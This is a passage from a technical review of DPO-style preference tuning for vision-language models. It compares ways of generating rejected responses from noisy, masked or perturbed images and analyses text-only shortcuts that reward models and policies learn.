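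Liu and colleagues object to comparing images in this way. The term Z(x) cancels only when both sides of the comparison have the same input, so losses that omit it when the images differ do not follow from DPO's theory, though they may still work.

Wu and colleagues tested the parts of EMPO on LLaVA-1.5 7B, this time with ranked answers from the RLAIF-V data:

| Training | Object HalBench, response level | MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate |
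|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 19.1% | 36.6% |
| EMPO | 7.2% | 25.6% |
| Without edited images | 10.8% | 34.4% |
| Without edited instructions | 8.5% | 30.9% |
| Without pairs of answers | 11.2% | 32.1% |
| Without extra weight on objects | 7.5% | 28.1% |

EMPO did better than plain DPO even without any pairs of answers, so comparing original and edited inputs is useful by itself, but the answers still matter a great deal. When EMPO used POVID's data instead of RLAIF-V's, its hallucination rate on Object HalBench was more than five times as high, at 38.1%, though this was still better than the 48.9% from plain DPO on POVID's data.

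The gains came with some loss of general perception. LLaVA-1.5's score on the perception part of MME fell from 1,496.7 to 1,389.8 with EMPO and to 1,356.7 with plain DPO.

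## Answers produced from a degraded or hidden image

Developers can degrade or hide the image and have the vision-language model answer anyway, instead of using GPT-4V to predict the model's mistakes. The model still has the prompt, the text so far and what it learned in training, so it tends to write what is usually true of such scenes. If noise covers the photograph of the dining table, "fork" may become more probable than "cup" after "a bowl and a".

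The answer a model gives when the image is degraded or hidden becomes the rejected response for the original image. It contains errors the model tends to make, in the model's own wording, and producing it requires no annotator or GPT-4V. But this only works if the model guesses at the missing details. It might instead describe the damage to the image, or give a vague answer that is still true.

### POVID's noisy images

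In the second stage of POVID, Zhou and colleagues add random noise to the training image in many small steps. After k steps, the noisy image is

$$v_k = \sqrt{\bar\xi_k}\; v + \sqrt{1-\bar\xi_k}\;\epsilon$$

where v is the original image, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ξ̄_k is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as k grows. The default is 500 steps. Amirloo and colleagues give the noise schedule from POVID's public code, which is enough to work out the two weights in the formula:

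| Noise steps | Weight of the image | Weight of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.96 |

At 500 steps the image still outweighs the noise. Zhou and colleagues want the picture to stay easy for people to recognise while the model becomes less certain about its details.

The policy then writes the rejected response one token at a time. At each position i, it sees the noisy image, the prompt x and the correct preceding text from the chosen response y_w, and picks the most probable token:

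$$y^n_i = \arg\max_{t}\; \pi_\theta(t \mid v_k, x, y_{w,<i})$$

In the dining table example, the policy receives "A dining table holds a bowl and a" and might predict "fork". For the next word, it receives the chosen response's "cup" instead of its own "fork", and predicts "beside". The full rejected response could be "A dining table holds a bowl and a fork beside the window." One error can't lead to another, so most of the rejected response should match the chosen one. The policy generates these responses during training, so they reflect its current behavior.

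Zhou and colleagues illustrate the effect with a picture of a knife and a plate. When the model continues a sentence that has just mentioned the knife, moderate noise in the image makes "fork" more probable than "plate". With more noise, the most probable word is "pixel".

### Two versions of the loss

POVID uses the noisy-image response y_n together with the response y_t that GPT-4V edited. The paper combines their log-probabilities in a single margin:

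$$m = \alpha\,\ell(y_w\mid v) - \left[\beta_1\,\ell(y_t\mid v) + \beta_2\,\ell(y_n\mid v_k)\right]$$

Here ℓ is the log-ratio of a response, as in the DPO loss, and α, β₁ and β₂ are weights. Amirloo and colleagues point out that the public code instead averages two ordinary DPO losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_n)$$

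The difference matters when the policy has learned to avoid one of the rejected responses but not the other. Suppose the implicit reward is 0.5 for the chosen response, −2.5 for GPT-4V's version and 0.3 for the noisy-image response. With a separate loss for each rejected response, the margins are 3.0 and 0.2, so the gradient weights are 0.05 and 0.45, and training concentrates on the noisy-image response. If the paper's formula gives each rejected response half the weight of the chosen one, the combined margin is 1.6 and both get a weight of 0.17. The large margin on GPT-4V's error then slows learning from the policy's own error.

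The paper's formula also scores the noisy-image response with the noisy image. This directly makes "fork" less likely when the image is noisy, but only indirectly when it is clear. Amirloo and colleagues use a loss that scores both responses with the original image.

Zhou and colleagues tested noisy images on LLaVA-1.5 without the errors inserted by GPT-4V. The response-level hallucination rate fell from 66.8% to 50.4%. The inserted errors alone reduced it more, and the two together worked best. They say noisy images improved every benchmark, but the POPE score fell slightly, to 85.2.

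### Comments on blur and broken phrases

Amirloo and colleagues found two problems with POVID's noisy images. The first is that the model can detect the noise and may describe it. When they let the model complete sentences about images with 500 steps of noise, it described one as a pixelated texture and another as very blurry.

No single noise level avoids this. At 300 steps, the noise was too weak to make the model misidentify a picture of Big Ben, but strong enough that it described a picture of a street sign as blurry.

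A response that says the image is blurry makes a poor rejected response. The model would rarely say this about a clear photograph anyway, so it learns little from being trained not to. The training could also make the model less willing to say that it can't read a sign in a photograph that really is blurry.

The second problem is that the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, not its own earlier output, so it can corrupt only part of a phrase. For Big Ben, POVID's procedure produced "Elizabeth Ben clock tower". The model apparently predicted "Elizabeth" as the start of "Elizabeth Tower", the building's official name, but the next prediction followed the correct word "Big", so it produced "Ben". The same answer contained "landraction", a mixture of "landmark" and "attraction".

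In the dining table example, if the chosen response says "a coffee cup", the model might predict "wine" in place of "coffee", as the start of "wine glass". But it predicts the next word from the chosen response's "coffee", so it predicts "cup", and the rejected response says "a wine cup". Such phrases are already improbable, so they too make poor rejected responses.

### Hiding image tokens and rejoining the answer

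Amirloo and colleagues try to fix both problems with bias-driven hallucination sampling (BDHS). They hide most of the image inside the model, so there is no visible noise to describe, and have the model complete whole stretches of text instead of single tokens.

BDHS draws a random number ρ_i between 0 and 1 for each image token (one of the vectors that represent the image) and hides the token if the number is below a threshold:

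$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (visible)} & \text{if } \rho_i \ge \rho_{\text{th}} \\ 0 \text{ (hidden)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With the threshold at 0.99, the language model can attend to about 1% of the image tokens, or about 20 out of 2,000. Amirloo and colleagues think such a high threshold works well because LLaVA 1.6, the model they tuned, encodes images with a lot of redundancy. They leave a few tokens visible to get more realistic errors.

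To write the rejected response, BDHS leaves the chosen response partway through each sentence and rejoins it at the start of the next:

1. Split the chosen response into sentences, and cut each sentence at a random position.
2. Keep the first part of the sentence and have the policy complete it, with most of the image hidden, until it reaches a full stop.
3. For the next sentence, give the policy the original earlier sentences, not its own versions.
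4. Join the completed sentences together.

If a sentence starts with "yes" or "no", BDHS swaps the word for its opposite half the time before cutting the sentence. Otherwise the model could often infer the rest of a short answer from its first word, even without the image.

Suppose the chosen response is "A dining table holds a bowl and a cup beside the window. The chairs are empty." BDHS might cut the first sentence after "a bowl and a", and the policy completes it with "fork on a white tablecloth." For the second sentence, the policy receives the original first sentence and the words "The chairs", and it generates "are made of dark wood." The rejected response is then "A dining table holds a bowl and a fork on a white tablecloth. The chairs are made of dark wood."

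Every phrase is now fluent, and each sentence still begins like the original. But the chairs might really be dark wood, because BDHS doesn't check the new text against the image.

A late cut can also leave the meaning unchanged. After "The chairs are", the model may write "empty" again. BDHS therefore compares the two responses using a small text-embedding model. If their cosine similarity is above 0.97, it draws new masks and new cuts, then tries again, up to five attempts in total. In the fifth, the policy writes the whole response without guidance from the original, and BDHS accepts it however similar it is.

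On 5,000 POVID examples, more than 74% of responses passed this check on the first attempt and over 90% by the fourth. When Amirloo and colleagues hid the whole image, 7% were still too similar after the fifth attempt. Those answers were either easy to predict or memorized, because LLaVA had already been trained on these images and prompts.

The check measures how much the two versions differ, not whether the new one is false, and it could also reject some useful pairs. If only "cup" changes to "fork" in a long description, the versions may be similar enough for BDHS to discard the pair, even though such a specific error gives DPO a precise signal.

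### What the model writes when it can't see

The table gives shortened versions of two examples from Amirloo and colleagues, each showing responses to the same image under different conditions. The responses marked "guided" come from BDHS's procedure of leaving and rejoining the original answer.

| Condition | Colour of a jetliner | Subject of a picture of Big Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Training answer | blue and red | the Big Ben clock tower |
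| Noise, 300 steps, guided | blue | Elizabeth Tower |
| Noise, 500 steps, guided | not visible because of pixelation | a pixelated texture |
| Noise, 500 steps, POVID's procedure | "not. white" | "a pattern Bang clock tower" |
| 98% of tokens hidden, guided | white | a clock tower with a blue sky |
| 99% hidden, guided | white | a tower that looks like a church steeple |
| All hidden, guided | white | a hand holding a smartphone |

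Hiding tokens produces the intended kind of error for the jetliner, since white is a common colour for aircraft. For the clock tower, the result depends on how many tokens are hidden. With 98% hidden, the answer is less specific but still correct about the tower, so DPO would train the model against a true statement. With 99% hidden, the answer is wrong but plausible. With all of them hidden, the answer is unrelated to the picture, and the model would be unlikely to make that mistake when the image is visible.

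After five attempts, over 99% of the responses produced from noisy images were sufficiently different, a higher share than when the whole image was hidden. Amirloo and colleagues warn that this result is misleading, because most of those responses are statements that the image is too blurry or noisy to judge.

### BDHS compared with GPT-4V's errors and noise

Amirloo and colleagues tuned LLaVA 1.6 7B on the same 5,000 images, prompts and chosen responses from POVID, changing only the rejected responses. The "offline" rows use rejected responses generated before training, and the "online" rows use ones the policy generates during training. MMHal-Bench-V is their version of MMHal-Bench, in which the judge, GPT-4o, is also given the image.

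| Source of rejected responses | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 43.94 | 68.13 |
| GPT-4V's errors | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 43.39 | 71.80 |
| GPT-4V's errors and POVID-style noise | 88.33 | 2.64 | 80.15 | 41.28 | 69.39 |
| BDHS with noisy images, offline | 88.60 | 2.48 | 84.53 | 41.38 | 75.16 |
| BDHS with hidden tokens, offline | 88.75 | 2.71 | 86.33 | 43.40 | 75.58 |
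| BDHS with hidden tokens, online | 88.83 | 2.99 | 85.03 | 43.12 | 74.09 |
| GPT-4V's errors and offline BDHS with hidden tokens | 88.56 | 2.72 | 85.35 | 43.26 | 75.05 |

Offline BDHS with hidden tokens doesn't use GPT-4V, and it did clearly better on LLaVA-Bench and object recall than training on rejected responses with GPT-4V's errors. But it did worse on MMHal-Bench-V, where its score of 2.71 was also slightly below the untuned model's. Longer descriptions might explain why the tuned model mentions more of what is in the image but doesn't hallucinate less by this measure, since they also offer more opportunities for mistakes.

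The online version scored 2.99 on MMHal-Bench-V, just above the model trained on GPT-4V's errors. This could mean that errors from the current policy are more useful than errors from its starting point. But the benchmark is small, and the online version did slightly worse than the offline one on LLaVA-Bench, MM-Vet and recall.

Amirloo and colleagues tested POVID-style noise only in combination with GPT-4V's pairs, so their table shows the effect of adding noise, not of noise alone. Adding noise lowered every score in the table except POPE, compared with using GPT-4V's pairs by themselves. Zhou and colleagues had found the opposite with LLaVA-1.5. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the broken phrases caused the drop, but the two studies also used different base models.

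The two offline BDHS rows without GPT-4V's errors compare noise with hidden tokens more cleanly, because both use the same guided procedure. Hidden tokens did better on MMHal-Bench-V, LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet, with almost the same recall. Noise still scored lower on MMHal-Bench-V when its level was varied from 100 to 500 steps, staying between 2.38 and 2.49.

Guidance from the original answer also raised the MMHal-Bench-V score. With 99% of the image tokens hidden, the score was 2.51 when the policy wrote whole responses without guidance and 2.71 with it. With 98% hidden, the scores were 2.25 and 2.68. With guidance, the exact threshold mattered less, and hiding the whole image gave a score of 2.80.

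BDHS raised recall to 75.5 even with only 100 steps of noise, where the noise has a weight of 0.06 and the image is almost intact. This was about as much as it raised recall with 99% of the tokens hidden. Much of the gain may therefore come from preferring the training answers to the model's own completions, whether or not the model could see the image properly. Running BDHS with a fully visible image would help to test this.

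Amirloo and colleagues also repeated the comparison with GPT-4V's method on different data. The chosen responses were LLaVA answers from VLFeedback, and the rejected ones came either from BDHS or from GPT-4, which inserted errors. The pattern was similar. Training with BDHS gave higher recall (72.4 versus 70.1), while training with GPT-4's edits scored higher on MMHal-Bench-V (3.01 versus 2.87) and LLaVA-Bench (88.6 versus 86.7). BDHS is a cheap substitute for a strong editor and better in some respects, but these experiments don't show that it reduces hallucination more.

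### Colour changes and low resolution: STIC

*Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents STIC, a method in which a model writes both the chosen and the rejected responses. The paper used 6,000 unlabelled COCO images. For the chosen response, the model follows a detailed prompt that guides it through the image step by step. About half of the rejected responses come from a prompt that asks for objects that could plausibly be in the scene. For the rest, the model gets an ordinary prompt and an image with altered colours or a lower resolution.

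The examples show a skier in a blue and yellow jacket. After the colour change, the model describes a purple jacket and a purple sky. This is wrong for the original image but presumably accurate for the altered one, so it is weak evidence about the model's tendencies. With the low-resolution image, the model still gets the colours right, but it can't tell whether the person is skiing or snowboarding and mentions motion blur. The misleading prompt makes it add typical scenery, such as snow-covered trees and fluffy clouds.

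STIC adds a term to the DPO loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. After DPO, a second stage of supervised training teaches the model to use its own descriptions when answering questions. The average score of LLaVA 1.6 7B on seven benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 58.7. About one point of that gain came from having the model describe each image before answering.

Deng and colleagues also tested what happens without the rejected responses:

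| Training | ScienceQA | TextVQA | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 68.9 | 60.3 | 77.3 |
| Chosen responses only | 71.8 | 63.7 | 76.7 |
| Full STIC | 75.3 | 65.2 | 79.2 |

The rejected responses helped on all three benchmarks, but this test doesn't separate the effect of damaged images from that of misleading prompts. None of the seven benchmarks is designed to measure hallucination. Because the model writes the chosen responses without any check, they can also contain hallucinations.

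*Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces a related method, BPO. It treats the model's tendencies from pretraining as an old preference and grounding in the image as a new one that has to replace it. The rejected responses are meant to expose the old tendencies. Like POVID, BPO creates these responses using both distorted images and errors that a model adds to the text.

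### Noise designed to hide the right answer: MBPO

Random noise affects the whole image, including parts that have nothing to do with the answer. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, instead calculate small pixel changes that make the chosen response less probable. Their method, MBPO, starts by selecting training examples whose answers depend heavily on the image. For each answer, they compute

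$$\text{IIG} = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid v, x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid v_{\text{blank}}, x)$$

IIG stands for image information gain, and v_blank is a black image of the same size. If the model can guess the answer without the picture, the two probabilities are similar and the gain is close to zero. Selecting examples with a high gain avoids answers that the model would still get right with the image hidden, as in some BDHS examples.

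They then change the image in 20 steps:

$$v^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(v^{(t)} + a \cdot \text{sign}\!\left(\nabla_v\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid v^{(t)},x)\right]\right)\right)$$

Each step moves every pixel by a small amount a in the direction that makes the chosen response less probable. Π_ε keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. For the dining table, the changes would make "cup" less probable after "a bowl and a". The model then answers the original question from the altered image, and its answer becomes the rejected response.

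Liu and colleagues alter one picture in two ways, with random noise and with calculated changes, and ask two models which historical landmarks are visible in each version. The answer from Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model, names the Colosseum and the Pantheon under the calculated changes but mentions only a castle under random noise. They conclude that random noise leads to general descriptions, whereas the calculated changes produce answers that reflect the language model's tendencies.

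One example can't establish that the model is guessing from habit. The calculated changes to the picture only need to make the correct answer improbable, and they could do that by making the vision encoder represent the picture as something else. The model's mistake would then come from misleading visual evidence.

The experiments nevertheless support using the calculated changes. Liu and colleagues trained two models with rejected responses from each kind of noise:

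| Training | Response-level rate, Qwen2-VL | Response-level rate, Qwen2.5-VL | MMHal-Bench rate, Qwen2-VL | MMHal-Bench rate, Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 10.9% | 14.1% | 34% | 42% |
| Random noise | 10.2% | 12.4% | 36% | 38% |
| Calculated changes | 7.8% | 7.5% | 33% | 38% |
| Full MBPO | 7.5% | 6.4% | 35% | 33% |

The calculated changes clearly reduced invented objects in descriptions more than random noise did, but on MMHal-Bench there was little or no difference between the two. Full MBPO also adds about 2,000 multiple-choice and yes/no questions and rewards the model for correct answers. It replaces DPO with a form of reinforcement learning, so its results don't show how well these rejected responses would work with the standard DPO loss.

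Liu and colleagues also trained both models on the public BPO and POVID data. With BPO's data, the response-level rate was 8.7% for Qwen2-VL and 9.9% for Qwen2.5-VL, lower than with the team's own random-noise pairs. POVID's data reduced the rate to 10.5% for Qwen2.5-VL but raised it slightly, to 11.6%, for Qwen2-VL.

### Removing an object that the scene suggests: HII-DPO

POVID, BDHS and MBPO use a degraded image to get an error, then train on the original image. *HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains on the altered image itself. HII stands for hallucination-inducing image, a picture with one typical object covered up, such as the sink in a bathroom. The rest of the scene stays visible and still suggests that object.

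They build the pairs in five steps:

1. GroundingDINO, a model that locates named objects in images, looks for COCO's 80 kinds of object.
2. A mask covers every instance of one kind. The detector checks the picture again, and the masking continues until it finds none.
3. The model being tuned describes the masked picture ten times. The picture stays in the dataset only if at least five descriptions mention the missing object.
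4. GroundingDINO checks the objects mentioned in the model's descriptions of these pictures.
5. Each pair consists of two sentences that follow the same earlier text. The chosen sentence mentions only objects that the detector finds, and the rejected sentence mentions at least one that it doesn't.

Suppose a mask covers the cup on the dining table, and the model still mentions a cup in six of ten descriptions. "The table holds a bowl and a cup" could then become the rejected sentence and "The table holds a bowl" the chosen one. The model must be trained on this pair with the masked photograph, because the rejected sentence is true of the original.

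Requiring five mentions in ten means that this particular model makes the error consistently, which random noise and hidden tokens can't guarantee. The detector also checks whether the rejected sentence is false, which BDHS doesn't do, although the detector will sometimes miss an object that is in the image.

Yang and colleagues compared HII-DPO with SENTINEL, an earlier method that also pairs single sentences that follow the same text. They tested both on ordinary benchmarks and on about 800 new masked pictures. For the masked pictures, the table shows how often descriptions mention the missing object and how often the model answers "yes" when asked directly whether the object is there.

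| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Object HalBench, response level | AMBER, answers with a hallucination | Masked pictures, descriptions | Masked pictures, yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 52.7% | 35.5% | 68.6% | 52.2% |
| SENTINEL | 5.5% | 14.6% | 38.8% | 38.3% |
| HII-DPO | 4.0% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 28.1% |

Both methods nearly eliminated invented objects on Object HalBench, and they differ by only four or five descriptions out of 300. HII-DPO's main advantage is on the masked pictures, which come from a different image collection than the training pictures but were made with the same masking procedure. If the masks are visible, the model may partly have learned to be careful about naming objects near a covered area.

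General ability was mostly preserved, with the MM-Vet score rising from 31.0 to 33.8 and VQAv2 accuracy falling from 78.5% to 77.8%. Yang and colleagues also used the masked images in pairs with the same answer but different images, as in *mDPO* (2024). This reduced hallucination further but lowered general scores.

The results depend on how well the detector and the masks work. With only one round of masking, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 4.0% to 9.2%, probably because parts of some objects remained visible and made the labels unreliable. The rate also rose when Yang and colleagues loosened the detector's confidence threshold (7.2%) or tightened it (9.3%).

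The method covers only those 80 kinds of object. It can teach a model not to mention a cup that isn't in the picture, but the pairs don't target errors about a cup's colour, its position or the number of cups. Those errors are much harder to create by covering part of a picture.

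## What a model can learn from a pair without looking at the image

The clearest evidence of shortcuts comes from training a model on one set of preference pairs and testing it on another. Amirloo and colleagues did this with reward models. A model got a pair right if it scored the chosen response higher, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Training data | Base model | Accuracy on POVID | Accuracy on RLHF-V | Accuracy on VLFeedback |
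|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | LLaVA 1.5 7B | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| RLHF-V | LLaVA 1.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| VLFeedback | LLaVA 1.5 7B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| POVID | LLaVA 1.6 7B | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| VLFeedback | LLaVA 1.6 7B | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| POVID and RLHF-V | LLaVA 1.6 7B | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

All the pairs were held out from training. If a model had learned nothing that carries over to another dataset, it would score about 0.50 there. Scores of 0.24 and 0.12 mean that it picks the wrong answer most of the time, so it must have learned a rule that works on one dataset and is backwards on the other.

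### Edited or original

The most obvious rule a model might learn without looking at the image is to prefer or reject edited text. In POVID, GPT-4V edited the chosen response to make the rejected one. In RLHF-V, a person edited the rejected response to make the chosen one. VLFeedback has no edited responses.

| Rule | POVID | RLHF-V | VLFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the unedited text | 1.00 | 0.00 | about 0.50 |
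| Prefer the edited text | 0.00 | 1.00 | about 0.50 |

The model trained on RLHF-V comes close to the second row. A model that ignored the image, preferred the edited text in 76% of pairs and guessed in the rest would score 0.88 on RLHF-V, 0.12 on POVID and 0.50 on VLFeedback. The trained model scored 0.86, 0.12 and 0.52.

This explanation fits the model trained on POVID less well. To score 0.99 on POVID, the model would have to apply the rule to almost every pair there, but its 0.24 on RLHF-V suggests that it applies the rule to only about half of those pairs, if it guesses on the others. Perhaps GPT-4V's edits are easier to recognise than people's corrections.

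It is a hypothesis that the models recognise the original text. Amirloo and colleagues did not examine which features the models used, and a similar rule, such as preferring the more predictable wording, might produce the same scores. Length is a less likely explanation. In POVID's printed example, the rejected response is longer, and RLHF-V's chosen responses would be shorter if annotators often delete invented objects. If both patterns are typical, a preference for short answers learned from one dataset would also work on the other instead of failing.

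Bad labels can't explain the result either. Amirloo and colleagues also showed LLaVA 1.6 7B the image and both answers and prompted it to pick the answer that had fewer hallucinations and was more helpful. Its choices matched the labels on 93% of POVID pairs and 82% of RLHF-V pairs, so one criterion fits both datasets, and the model can apply it when prompted. After training on POVID as a reward model, the same base model matched only 34% of the RLHF-V labels.

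Training on both datasets together makes any simple rule about editing useless, because the rule is right on one and wrong on the other. After this training, LLaVA 1.6 scored 0.97 on POVID and 0.68 on RLHF-V, which supports the hypothesis. But its accuracy on VLFeedback rose only from 0.59 to 0.63, and LLaVA 1.5 reached just 0.53 there after the same training. The models may have learned two separate rules, that GPT-4V's edits are bad and people's edits are good, which would help them little with unedited answers.

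### What happens when a policy trains on the shortcut

Amirloo and colleagues then used the reward models for reinforcement learning with two standard algorithms, PPO and RLOO. The policy's answers collapsed with the POVID reward model. Training with the VLFeedback reward model was stable but didn't reliably beat plain DPO.

If the reward model learned to rank answers by whether they had been edited, that could explain the collapse. During reinforcement learning the policy writes every answer and none is edited, so the reward model would have no sound basis for ranking them. Amirloo and colleagues instead point to VLFeedback's size and its ranked model answers, which are closer to what the reward model has to score during reinforcement learning.

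DPO can still work well on pairs that would train a poor reward model, and POVID's pairs do reduce hallucination. DPO never uses a separate model to score new answers, and where one response says "cup" and the other says "fork", it directly changes the probabilities of those words. But an obvious cue can weaken this effect. In side experiments, Amirloo and colleagues had a less capable language model insert the errors, or added tags such as "This response is factually incorrect" to the rejected responses. The tuned policy did worse in both cases.

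This may happen because learning to avoid the tag lowers the pair's DPO weight. Suppose the tag has five tokens, β is 0.1, and training makes each token about 55 times less probable than under the reference model. The tag then adds 2 to the margin, and the pair's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.12, so the pair contributes much less to making "fork" less likely.

Ranked pairs can have a similar problem with style. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that the chosen responses in MM-RLHF often come from the stronger models in the pool, so a reward model can learn to recognise how those models write. To avoid this, they pick one model at random for each prompt and sample all the candidate answers from it, much as RLAIF-V does with the policy. If every candidate is good, the same model answers again from a noisy image to produce a worse one.

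If every candidate is poor, however, a proprietary model is given a reference answer and writes a better response. Authorship is again a cue in those pairs, though Zhang and colleagues vary which proprietary model they use. Their reward model averaged 80.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 75.2% for the previous best. That gain also reflects new training data and repeated filtering, so it doesn't show how much removing style differences helped.

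### DPO with the images removed

A more direct test is to run DPO with the images removed. *mDPO* does this with Bunny, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images scored about the same as the one trained with them, or slightly better. The paper calls this problem unconditional preference, because the policy learns to prefer one answer regardless of the image.

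To see how this can happen, split the implicit reward into two parts:

$$\hat r(v,x,y) = f(x,y) + g(v,x,y)$$

Here v is the image, x is the text prompt, f is the implicit reward the answer gets without an image, and g is whatever the image adds. The DPO margin is then

$$m = \left[f(x,y_w) - f(x,y_l)\right] + \left[g(v,x,y_w) - g(v,x,y_l)\right]$$

The first bracket alone can widen the margin, as length did in the earlier example, and the loss does not require the second bracket to contribute.

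The no-image experiment compares two small effects. Ordinary DPO raised Bunny's MMHal-Bench score only from 2.11 to 2.28 and lowered its hallucination rate from 58% to 56%, a difference of about two answers out of 96. The pairs came from VLFeedback, where style and authorship vary a lot, so pairs that differ by one word might give a different result. A model trained without images can also still use them at test time. It may have learned to avoid a word such as "fork", which would reduce hallucination on many images without improving perception.

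### One answer, two images

mDPO's remedy is a second kind of pair, with the same answer but different images. The altered image v′ is a random crop of less than 20% of the original. The additional margin is

$$m_{\text{image}} = \hat r(v,x,y_w) - \hat r(v',x,y_w) = g(v,x,y_w) - g(v',x,y_w)$$

The text-only part f cancels because both sides have the same prompt and answer. In the dining table example, the policy has to make "A dining table holds a bowl and a cup beside the window" more likely with the full photograph than with a crop that shows only the window. A preference for short answers or for GPT-4V's style can't help it do this.

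The policy could still learn a different shortcut, which is to recognise cropped images and make every detailed answer less likely for them. How the team alters the image therefore matters. Bunny's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 40.7% when v′ was an unrelated image and 27.0% with the small crops. The team suggests that unrelated images are too easy to tell apart from the original.

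mDPO also adds an anchor, a loss term that pushes the implicit reward of the chosen response above zero. This counters the tendency of DPO to make both responses less likely. The table shows the effect of each part on Bunny.

| Training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, response level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
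| DPO with anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO with image pairs | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| Full mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The image pairs helped more than the anchor, and the two worked best together. The largest gain was on MMHal-Bench questions with a false premise about the image, where the average score rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO, out of six. There are only about a dozen such questions, but they are a good test of whether the model's answers are based on the image rather than on the prompt's claims about it.

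Tuning may reduce hallucination partly by making answers less detailed. On AMBER, Bunny's answers covered 75.6% of the annotated content before tuning, 74.1% after DPO and 67.4% after mDPO. The drop of eight percentage points after mDPO is a substantial loss of detail, though the team calls it minor. LLaVA-1.5 had no such loss. Its coverage was 51.8% before tuning and 52.4% after mDPO, while the share of its answers with a hallucination fell from 34.7% to 24.5%.

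### Two images, each with its own answer

Liu and colleagues, who developed SymMPO, agree that models need more training on visual differences, but dispute how mDPO provides it. One objection is that the term Z, as noted for EMPO, doesn't cancel when the images differ. If u is the margin that mDPO computes for an image pair, the weight in the full derivation is

$$\sigma(-(u+c)), \qquad c = \beta\log Z(v,x) - \beta\log Z(v',x)$$

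Existing methods set c to zero, so every image pair has a weight of 0.50 at the start of training, when u is zero. The weight should be 0.27 when c = 1 and 0.73 when c = −1.

The objection is mathematically sound, but c doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so leaving it out changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction. The error is therefore less serious than "non-rigorous" might suggest, though the experiments don't measure its effect.

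They also object that mDPO's image pairs never compare a right answer with a wrong one. SymMPO instead uses CLIP, a model that represents images as vectors, to match each image with the most similar one in the dataset. Each image's correct answer also serves as the rejected response for the other image.

Suppose a second photograph shows a similar table with a bowl and a fork. The caption with the cup is then chosen for the first photograph and rejected for the second, and the caption with the fork is the reverse. A rule that ignores the images is right once and wrong once. Let d be the text-only difference f(x, y) − f(x, y′), where y and y′ are the two captions. If the images contribute nothing, the loss on the two comparisons is

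$$-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$$

The loss is smallest at d = 0, where it is 1.39, and rises to 2.25 at d = 2. Any text-only preference therefore increases the loss, whatever its source. This seems to me a stronger argument for SymMPO than the one about Z.

The full method still includes ordinary DPO pairs, so shortcuts can enter through those. It also has an anchor and a margin term, which keeps the preference equally strong for both images. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B with each method on the same 21,400 image-prompt pairs:

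| Training | Object HalBench, response level | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER, yes/no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 56.5% | 56.2% | 71.8% |
| DPO | 12.9% | 49.0% | 71.3% |
| mDPO | 19.9% | 50.0% | 80.6% |
| SymMPO | 19.5% | 42.7% | 82.6% |
| SymMPO without symmetric pair loss | 18.1% | 50.0% | 81.7% |
| SymMPO without anchor | 21.6% | 59.4% | 79.5% |

Plain DPO greatly reduced invented objects in descriptions but did not improve accuracy on yes/no questions. A model can describe a scene more accurately by no longer mentioning the objects it tends to invent. That doesn't help when a question names the object and the model has to check whether it is there.

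Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, found a similar difference with a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Its accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions was 83.9% before tuning, 71.8% with DPO, 82.9% with mDPO and 85.4% with SymMPO. Two research groups, using different base models and different preference pairs, have now found that DPO scored well below both mDPO and SymMPO on these questions.

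It is less clear that the symmetric pairs caused SymMPO's improvement. Removing the loss on these pairs lowered AMBER accuracy by less than one point and led to seven more hallucinated answers out of 96 on MMHal-Bench. Removing the anchor had a larger effect on both. SymMPO's advantage over mDPO on MMHal-Bench is also only seven answers.

### Context blindness

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, measure whether extra information strengthens a model's preference for the right answer. They give the model an image, a question and a helpful caption, and compute the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. Then they remove the caption and compute it again. The difference is the contextual preference gain (CPG):

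$$\text{CPG} = m(v,q,c) - m(v,q,\varnothing)$$

In this formula, q is the question, c is the caption and ∅ means there is no caption. If the margin between "cup" and "fork" is 1.2 with a caption that mentions the cup and 1.1 with no caption, CPG is 0.1.

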